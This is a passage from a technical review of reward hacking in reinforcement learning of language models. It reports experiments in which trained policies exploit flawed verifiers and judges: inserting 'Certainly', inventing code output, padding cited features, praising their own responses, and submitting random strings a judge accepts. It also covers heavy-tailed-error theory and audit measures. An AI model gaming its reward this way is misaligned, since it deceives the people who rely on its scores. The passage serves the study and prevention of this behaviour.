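The evidence for the general shape of these curves, a rise followed by a fall, is stronger than the evidence for the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

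Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the verifier and K is the KL divergence allowed. In their model every response has an independent quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so no selection method can do better than finding the best of those 2M. Allowing more KL than about log M then brings no further gain in quality and risks overoptimization.

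They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000 and N up to 8,192. For the smallest verifier, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The first two figures are too close to show which form is right. For the larger verifiers, the square root fit better when the preference labels had no noise. With either form, returns from more data diminish quickly. The 500-fold increase in M that they tested raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

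### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Independent, normally distributed errors can slow the rise in quality but can't reverse it, so the declines that Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation. One candidate is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of its error. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful.

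Suppose a verifier's score is the sum of an output's quality, which is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. One output in 1,000 then has an error above 10, while fewer than one in 3 million has a quality above 5. A score above 10 is therefore almost always due to error, and the outputs that get one have about average quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the policy's starting average as the threshold rises.

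A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the average score. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty for exploiting them can be tiny. In the example, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. Suppose a new policy produces such outputs once in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1.5, and the divergence is

KL = 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.013

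If scores were normal with the same standard deviation, an equal rise would require a KL of at least 0.64, about fifty times as much. A policy that uses errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 outputs gets the same rise with a KL of only 0.002. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy enough tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no improvement in quality. By contrast, the chi-squared divergence in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is large, at about 1,000 for the policy that uses errors above 1,000.

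These proofs show that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They used an automated search to find token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored highly. The best sequence scored only 1.9 points above the average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. Bounded scores, such as pass or fail, do rule out a heavy tail, but an exploit can still get the maximum score.

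Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline in Gao's experiments came from errors that depended on quality. Such errors can do harm even if they are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the verifier makes large normally distributed errors on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality and none on the others. Almost all the highest-scoring outputs are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, so their quality can't rise much beyond one standard deviation above average, however strong the selection.

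Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the worst outputs get the largest errors. Average quality among the top scorers then drops to its minimum. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², average quality falls as 1/m², where m is the score threshold. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, it falls faster, as 1/m³. A light tail therefore doesn't guarantee safety if errors and quality are related.

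### Choosing programs by score or by execution

Reddy M and Karmakar compared a learned verifier with a sound one on tasks where running a program gives its true reward. Each task had a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as adding one or squaring. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The learned verifier was trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task to predict a candidate's reward without running it, based on the candidate's length and how often each operation and each pair of adjacent operations appeared.

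With either verifier, the average true reward was 0.079 at N = 1. Selecting the winner by execution raised it steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. With selection by the learned verifier, the verifier's own score kept rising, but the true reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048. Reddy M and Karmakar write that optimization pressure "inverts" an unsound verifier, which is too strong, because the final reward was still slightly above its starting level. For the same reason, this would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although nearly all the benefit of the extra sampling was lost.

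The decline did not recur in a larger replication with about ten billion possible programs. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that a weak verifier would collapse again, but its true reward levelled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096. A stronger verifier was still improving at N = 4,096, where it reached 0.357. Both fell further behind execution as N grew. At N = 4,096, the weak verifier obtained 32% of execution's reward and the stronger one obtained 59%. The weak verifier's correlation with true reward was about 0.50, so the formula for normal distributions would have given 50% of execution's reward.

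Sampling is also slower than step-by-step search at finding a verifier's errors. In the smaller set of tasks, Reddy M and Karmakar ran a search that repeatedly tried 16 small changes to a program and kept the one with the highest score. When a learned verifier that was not retrained did the scoring, the search reached the maximum score within about 15 steps, or 240 candidates, and the true reward then stayed at 0.178. When the score came from executing the program, the same search reached a true reward of 0.869. Reinforcement learning is more like this search than like best-of-N, because each step builds on outputs that scored well earlier.

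They also tested language models as judges of real Python programs, again without training a policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs and judged them without running them. Choosing the program with the highest score obtained 84% of the reward that choosing by execution would have obtained at N = 2, and 73% at N = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. The weaker judge's scores correlated with true reward at only about 0.12, but choosing by them still found good programs most of the time. The scores were coarse and bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers an ordinary correlation more than it harms the selection of good programs. A rank correlation predicted the judge's performance much better.

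The judge made its worst errors on programs that were not written to deceive it. Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong programs, but most of them worked, and the judge underrated them by an average of 0.21 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Among 32 ordinary attempts at each problem, the most overrated program was overrated by an average of 0.53. Finding that program requires knowing the true rewards, so best-of-N would not always pick it. But on 13% of the problems where the attempts differed in quality, the judge gave at least 0.8 to a program whose true reward was 0.2 or less.

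## Which verifier errors do harm: controlled experiments

Unlike best-of-N, training can make a rewarded mistake more common. Whether it does depends on the kind of verifier error that caused the mistake to be rewarded. Researchers have studied this by training models against verifiers whose errors they planted or could measure.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic verifier errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, as when a program reverses one verdict in ten at random. The chance of a systematic error depends on something else in the problem or the response, such as a word or an output format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors because, unlike random errors, they follow a pattern.

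### Random errors

Let a be the share of correct responses that a verifier rejects and b the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A correct response earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b, so the difference is

J = 1 − a − b

The judge in the earlier example, which accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.85, the difference between those rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including a mathematical analysis by Ali Rad and colleagues. In that analysis, a policy learns at a rate scaled by J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Random errors would therefore slow training without changing where it ends, as long as J stays positive.

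In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random verifier error a model can tolerate during training. They trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. Each exercise has three unit tests, and the reward is the share a program passes. With probability p, the training code reversed every test result for a whole group of responses. They then scored the trained model on 90 other exercises without reversing any results.

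Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within one point of that at every noise level tested up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence intervals are wider than most of these differences; at 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The noise was also not applied to the penalty for leaving out the code block, so better formatting may account for part of the rise from the starting score of 0.487.

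Reversing a whole group's results is a mild error. If all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing all their results gives eight equal rewards and no training signal. If the code reverses each program's results independently with 10% probability, at least one program's reward changes in 57% of such groups. When exactly one changes, that program gets an advantage of about −2.5 although it is as good as the others. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 10% noise, independent reversals lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while whole-group reversals lowered it only to 0.891. The figure for independent reversals comes from just two runs.

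If random errors only slow learning, more computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, added random false positives and false negatives, and varied the number of responses per problem. The loss in accuracy persisted even with substantially more responses. Rad's result concerns where training without a KL penalty would eventually settle, whereas real runs stop after a fixed number of steps.

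Experiments differ on whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. False negatives did more harm in Mitsuhashi's runs, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after training with a clean verifier, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. False positives also did more harm in Rad's programming experiments.

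GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may explain part of this. In a large group, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 10% of responses to a problem are correct, this difference is 3.3 with a perfect verifier, 3.1 with 10% false negatives and 2.3 with 10% false positives. If 90% are correct, the figures for false negatives and false positives swap. Random false positives should therefore do more harm on hard problems, and random false negatives more on easy ones. GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic is relatively easy, while Rad's policies scored only 20.8 on their programming problems even with a clean verifier.

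### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps of 256 responses each. Both models answered about 20% of the sums correctly at the start and reached about 90% when trained with an accurate verifier.

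| Planted error | What the policy learned to do | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | No special behaviour | Rises late |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Avoid the mark | Rises late |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Answer in Chinese (Qwen) or fool the language detector (OLMo) | Rises later still |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Give approximate answers | Levels off too low |
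| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Open with the word, then reason mostly correctly | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Write code and invent its output | Falls to nearly zero |

The false negatives did little lasting harm, even though the verifier that rejected English initially rejected almost every correct answer. Wrong answers still received no reward, so the policy only had to find a way of writing the correct answer that the verifier would accept. If a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, no such way exists, and the policy gets no useful signal there.

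With the verifier that accepted approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned a reward of 1, so every advantage was close to zero and learning stalled. Random false positives at a rate of 50% did less harm, because the model could not raise their rate by changing its behaviour.

The two words had such different effects because the policy learned the style of response in which each word normally appears, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers. "Certainly" opens an ordinary worked solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. "Python" led to code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%. Accuracy under the clean verifier was 85.6%.

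Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from an accurate verifier. It is positive if those responses are better than their group's average. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Among common phrases, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive value could spread along with correct answers, while those with a negative value became rarer and did no harm.

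A verifier with a lower error rate can therefore do more harm. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the truth, the initial false-positive rate fell but the policies were less accurate after training. With errors accepted on only one side, the right answer is no longer in the middle of the accepted range, so the verifier rewards consistent over- or underestimates.

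With an accurate verifier on every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the collapse required an accurate verifier on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Code tests that accept wrong programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring verifier errors. MBPP has about three original tests per exercise, and a later project generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in five 400-step runs and the extra tests in another five. A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

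The original tests gave rewards 8.37 percentage points higher during training. On 292 other exercises scored with the extra tests, the two sets of policies differed by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. But both sets of policies had improved by only about 2 points, so a 0.75-point loss would be about a third of the gain.

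Some of the extra tests are faulty, so not every false positive was a bad program. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 48% were incorrect programs, with a confidence interval of 36–61%. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, all the passing programs were false positives, so training rewarded only false positives.

The policy still didn't learn to produce more false positives. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and their share didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps. The weak tests therefore inflated the score from the start but added little to its increase during training. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors rather than causing new ones.

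One reason may be that a wrong program that passes one exercise doesn't help with the next. The word "Certainly" worked on every sum, so the policy had another chance to learn it with each problem. The 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong in MBPP's most persistent source of false positives were all different.

Zhang could predict which exercises would produce the most false positives. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across exercises, the rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. This method predicts where wrong programs will earn rewards, but not how much harm those rewards will do.

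### Explanations with an exact true score

Arunkumar and colleagues wanted verifiers with realistic flaws on a task where they could still compute the true quality of every response. The task is to explain a decision made by a set of authorization rules. The rules allow or block an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten features that include the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations of these features.

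A set of features is a sufficient reason if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. Suppose the rules block any email from an intern that contains a password. For such an email, the tool, the role and the password together are a minimal sufficient reason. The program lists every minimal sufficient reason for each decision, then compares them with the features that the explanation cites:

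- Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason it matches best.
- The true reward is 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision.

One explanation late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55.

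The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier. Two, the sufficiency verifier and the recall-only verifier, can't detect padding (citing irrelevant features). The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features settle the decision, and the recall-only verifier drops precision from the formula. The outcome-only verifier checks only the stated decision. Another verifier misreads each feature as cited or uncited with a fixed probability. The last three are a verifier missing one of the rules, one that can't distinguish certain related features, and a language model that judges which features the explanation cites.

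They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations, then trained it against each verifier for 150 steps. The true reward on 96 cases from unseen rule sets was 0.731 after fine-tuning. The table shows it after the 150 steps, with two figures where they did two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
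| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Missing a rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

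Training had four kinds of outcome, the first of which was hacking by padding. In the first run against the sufficiency verifier, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the unseen cases while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward gave an average true reward of 0.871. The number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, but the explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. Because the true reward ended below its starting level, the result meets even Laidlaw and colleagues' lenient test for hacking.

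The outcome-only verifier instead gave the policy little training signal. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

Misread features diluted the signal, which could do as much damage as hacking. If a verifier has a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, it makes at least one error on about 80% of responses, compared with 15% of responses if the same error rate applied to whole verdicts. Training settings also mattered. In earlier runs with smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on the size of each update, the true reward fell to 0.083 under 15% noise, and to 0.401 in one run with the exact reward.

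The other three verifiers did little or no harm. In the two runs with a missing rule, the verifier's score ended training at 0.619 and 0.458, while the true reward was 0.875 and 0.840. A developer watching the verifier's score would have thought the policy was doing badly. The score was too low, but it ranked responses almost correctly, which is what matters for GRPO.

### Auditing a verifier before training

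The selection error in the table is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations that differ in true reward, with ties counting as half an error. Measuring it requires no policy. The researchers took 60 cases and used templates to write six explanations of each: a faithful one, one with half of the right reason, one citing every feature, one giving only the decision, one with the wrong decision, and one citing only distractors. They scored them all with both the flawed verifier and the exact one. In their first audit, on a fixed set of rules, the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance.

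The same scores give the sign of the gap. A verifier is optimistic if it scores the explanations above their true reward on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. Arunkumar and colleagues define the damage as the true reward lost relative to the exact verifier, and fitted

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with an update

with β at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 gives 0.207, close to the actual damage of 0.204. For the outcome-only run the formula gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158. The share of steps with an update requires a short trial run.

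They interpret the higher β as showing that optimistic errors are more dangerous, because a policy can learn the behaviour that earns undeserved marks. The first set of runs is weak evidence for this. The recall-only verifier and the one that misread 15% of features had almost the same selection error and did about the same damage (0.179 for the first, 0.193 and 0.223 for the second). The recall-only verifier comes out worse in the formula only because half its steps produced no update, so it did its damage in fewer steps.

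The audit behind the table and the formula also came after the first set of runs, so the formula describes those runs rather than predicting them. The replication was a better test. The researchers rewrote the training program in other software and varied the model, its initial fine-tuning and the numerical precision. The missing-rule and confused-feature verifiers were again harmless. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. Misread features caused damage of between 0.018 and 0.071, while the recall-only verifier caused 0.122, so the optimistic verifier was clearly worse here.

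The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier reduced quality by 0.218 on average in the original runs but by only 0.017–0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for the difference. Within the replication, the policy's starting ability did affect the size of the loss. With more initial fine-tuning, the loss for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, rose from almost zero to 0.087. The evidence supports using selection error and the sign of the gap to decide which verifiers to distrust, but not to forecast how much quality a run will lose. It comes from a single type of task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

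The policy also padded its citations on real authorization rules it had never seen. On average, it cited 96.5% of the relevant reason, but its precision was among the lowest of the models tested. It still had the highest combined score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happens to score well on those rules.

### Which features a policy exploits first

A real judge may have several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study how quickly a policy finds different ones. They add a single known bias to a judge's score:

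reward = clean score + α × bias

A language model assigns the clean score using a rubric. The bias is 1 if a second judge detects a particular feature in the response and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5. In the earlier model of a score, V = Q + F + e, the clean score stands in for quality, Q, and α × bias is F, the construct-irrelevant part.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions from the VerInstruct data set and on medical questions from HealthBench. The rewarded features were specific words, a particular format, praise for the response itself, and a tone that includes blessings. The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight combinations of data set and feature. The onset of exploitation is the first step at which both the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature pass set thresholds. Because the choice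 of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result.

| Data set and rewarded feature | Odds ratio before onset | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |

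The odds ratio compares how often good and poor responses contain the feature during the first 60 steps. If 5% of good responses and 9% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.053 and 0.099, and the ratio is 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

Within each data set, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets, probably because the policy is also learning the real task early in training. As successful responses become more probable, so do any features they happen to contain. A feature that tends to appear in successful responses therefore spreads before the policy has gained much from the bias itself. The rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues studied spread in the same way.

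Features such as length, a source of construct-irrelevant variance in real judges, are fairly useful for grading ordinary responses because they often go with quality. That correlation also makes them likely to be the first features a policy exploits. The CHERRL evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from six runs and even the highest odds ratios are barely above 1. How common a feature is at the start of training may also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains why the policy never exploited two combinations, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

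The features that the model exploited last did the most harm. On HealthBench's own measure, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. It still improved slightly with the biases towards certain words (44.4) and blessings (43.2), but with the bias towards self-praise it fell to 36.1. The self-praise bias also did the most harm on an instruction-following benchmark, where the model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a bias.

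After onset, exploitation seems to grow more slowly when the feature is harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise but only 66% of the time for the format. In training, use of the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, and this hardly changed when α was 0.3 or 1.0. Exploitation began earlier with a larger α, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear.

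### Why studies of noise disagree

Gupta and Joshi argue that distinguishing the kinds of error resolves most of the conflict over noisy rewards. Plesner and colleagues resampled their errors each time an exercise came up, so no wrong program earned a reward consistently. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang instead replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. The verifier then rewarded the same mistake every time and rejected the right answer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

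The harm depends on the model as well as the type of error. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model still reached 72% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Some of the apparent tolerance of verifier errors may come from what the model already knew. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but hardly helped Llama models. Researchers still dispute the reason. The Qwen model may have seen the test before, since when given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so a small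 loss from noisy rewards on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that the verifier was good enough.

Whether a verifier error appears harmful can also depend on the length of the training run. Against the CHERRL judge that rewarded self-praise, the policy took at least 460 steps to start hacking. This bias was the most damaging in the experiment, but a researcher who stopped at step 400 would have classed it as harmless.

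## Validity over the course of training with model-based verifiers and rubrics

Researchers deliberately introduced many of the errors in those experiments, such as the biases that Wang and colleagues added to their judge, but most developers train against verifiers whose errors are unintended. Researchers track validity in such a run by grading each checkpoint's outputs with both the training verifier and a stronger reference verifier, then checking whether the scores diverge.

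The change in the gap matters more than its size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it can neither create nor remove a divergence. But the bias may change during training. For example, if the reference verifier gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, the curves will separate even if the training verifier is working properly.

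### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first tested the rule-based checkers that most projects use for mathematics. The researchers collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label each one as right or wrong. On 1,000 of these, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.93. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was over 99%, but their recall, the share of correct answers that they accept, averaged only 86%. For example, the checkers rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

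The rule-based checkers had lower recall on answers from stronger models, which can solve complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. On a set of general science questions, one checker recognized only 47% of the correct answers. Such errors make the score understate progress. If a policy's true accuracy rises from 50% to 70% while the checker's recall falls from 95% to 88%, the score rises from 47.5% to 61.6%, or 14 points instead of 20. Because precision is so high, almost all of that 14-point gain comes from correct answers.

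To recover the missed answers, Huang and colleagues added a language model that judges only the answers the rules reject. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the rules alone, and to 57.3% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second judge.

They then tried to improve that judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

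In training, however, the fine-tuned judge did worse. GPT-4o, used as an oracle, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint. The reward and the oracle's score stayed close for about 450 iterations. The reward then rose sharply without a matching rise in the oracle's score, benchmark accuracy fell, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a lone symbol or a long string of random characters, which the judge accepted. The run's best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. With the untuned judge, the reward and the oracle's score stayed close.

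GPT-4o is an imperfect oracle here because it had also labelled the static test and the fine-tuning data, so a judge trained to agree with it might make the same mistakes. But shared mistakes would have hidden the divergence rather than caused it, and benchmark accuracy, which was measured by a rule-based checker, fell at the same time.

The static tests showed almost no sign of the problem. On answers to problems from DeepScaleR, the training set, the rules combined with the untuned judge had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall, compared with 98.3% and 97.3% with the fine-tuned judge. These answers came from a strong reasoning model that was solving the problems, so they included few or no examples of what the policy later learned to write.

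### Why accuracy did not predict robustness

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer. On five of six representative kinds, the fine-tuned judge was easier to fool than the untuned one. It accepted 35% of answers that merely claimed authority, compared with 22% for the untuned judge. The fine-tuned judge did better on random characters, accepting 11% compared with 21%, yet random characters were among the exploits the policy found. A judge's acceptance rate is evidently not enough to predict what a policy will exploit.

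Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller policy. In three pairs of runs on hard problems, each pair starting from the same checkpoint, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three and the untuned judge in one. They then used 24 runs with four judges to test which measurements made before training predict whether a policy will exploit a given pattern. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judge's static accuracy scored 0.379, so policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. With only four judges, this is weak evidence that accuracy makes exploitation more likely, but accuracy clearly does not protect against it.

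A measure they call exposure scored 0.974:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the number of responses per training step that contain it and that the judge rewards. For example, if 2% of a policy's 256 responses per step consist of a particular empty claim and the judge accepts 60% of these, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited anything, the pattern it exploited first always had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

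The untrained policy almost never produced such responses. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 among 174,760, which gives an exposure below 0.03, so they fine-tuned the policy to produce them more often. Huang's policy produced them without this step. Scale may partly explain the difference, since Huang's run generated 8,192 responses per iteration, or 3.7 million over 450 iterations. At a rate of 19 in 174,760, about 400 of these would be worthless. That is within the range in Lyu's main runs, where patterns took hold after being rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The match may be a coincidence, because the two policies differ and each response counts for less in a larger batch. Still, a short run with a small batch is a poor test of whether a judge will remain valid in a large run.

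Exposure depends on the policy as well as the judge, and a verifier benchmark contains no information about the policy that someone will later train. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts label 3,989 answers that a single reasoning model had written to difficult science and mathematics questions. The best specialized verifier was 96% accurate on the chemistry questions, but that figure applies only to answers like these.

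### Medical and science rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026) tested verifiers that score responses against rubrics instead of checking final answers, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the verifier marked as met. In each domain, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B.

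A panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier, so any gap between its scores and the reward came from the verifier, not the rubric.

The exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's newly earned credit is false. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not do so at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. Then

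exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel judges accept the one worth 5 and reject the one worth 3, but they disagree about the one worth 2. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. Disputed criteria don't count as exploitation, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

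| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 83% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 76% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 92% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 92% | 19–28%, no trend |

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

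Part of the exploitation rate reflects verifier error that existed before training. At that point, the weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. The panel credited only about a quarter of the criteria, so roughly a third of the weak verifier's credits were already false. By the same calculation, about a sixth of the strong verifier's credits were false before training, close to its exploitation rate throughout training. The effect of training shows in the weak verifier's exploitation rate, which rose from 39% to 65%.

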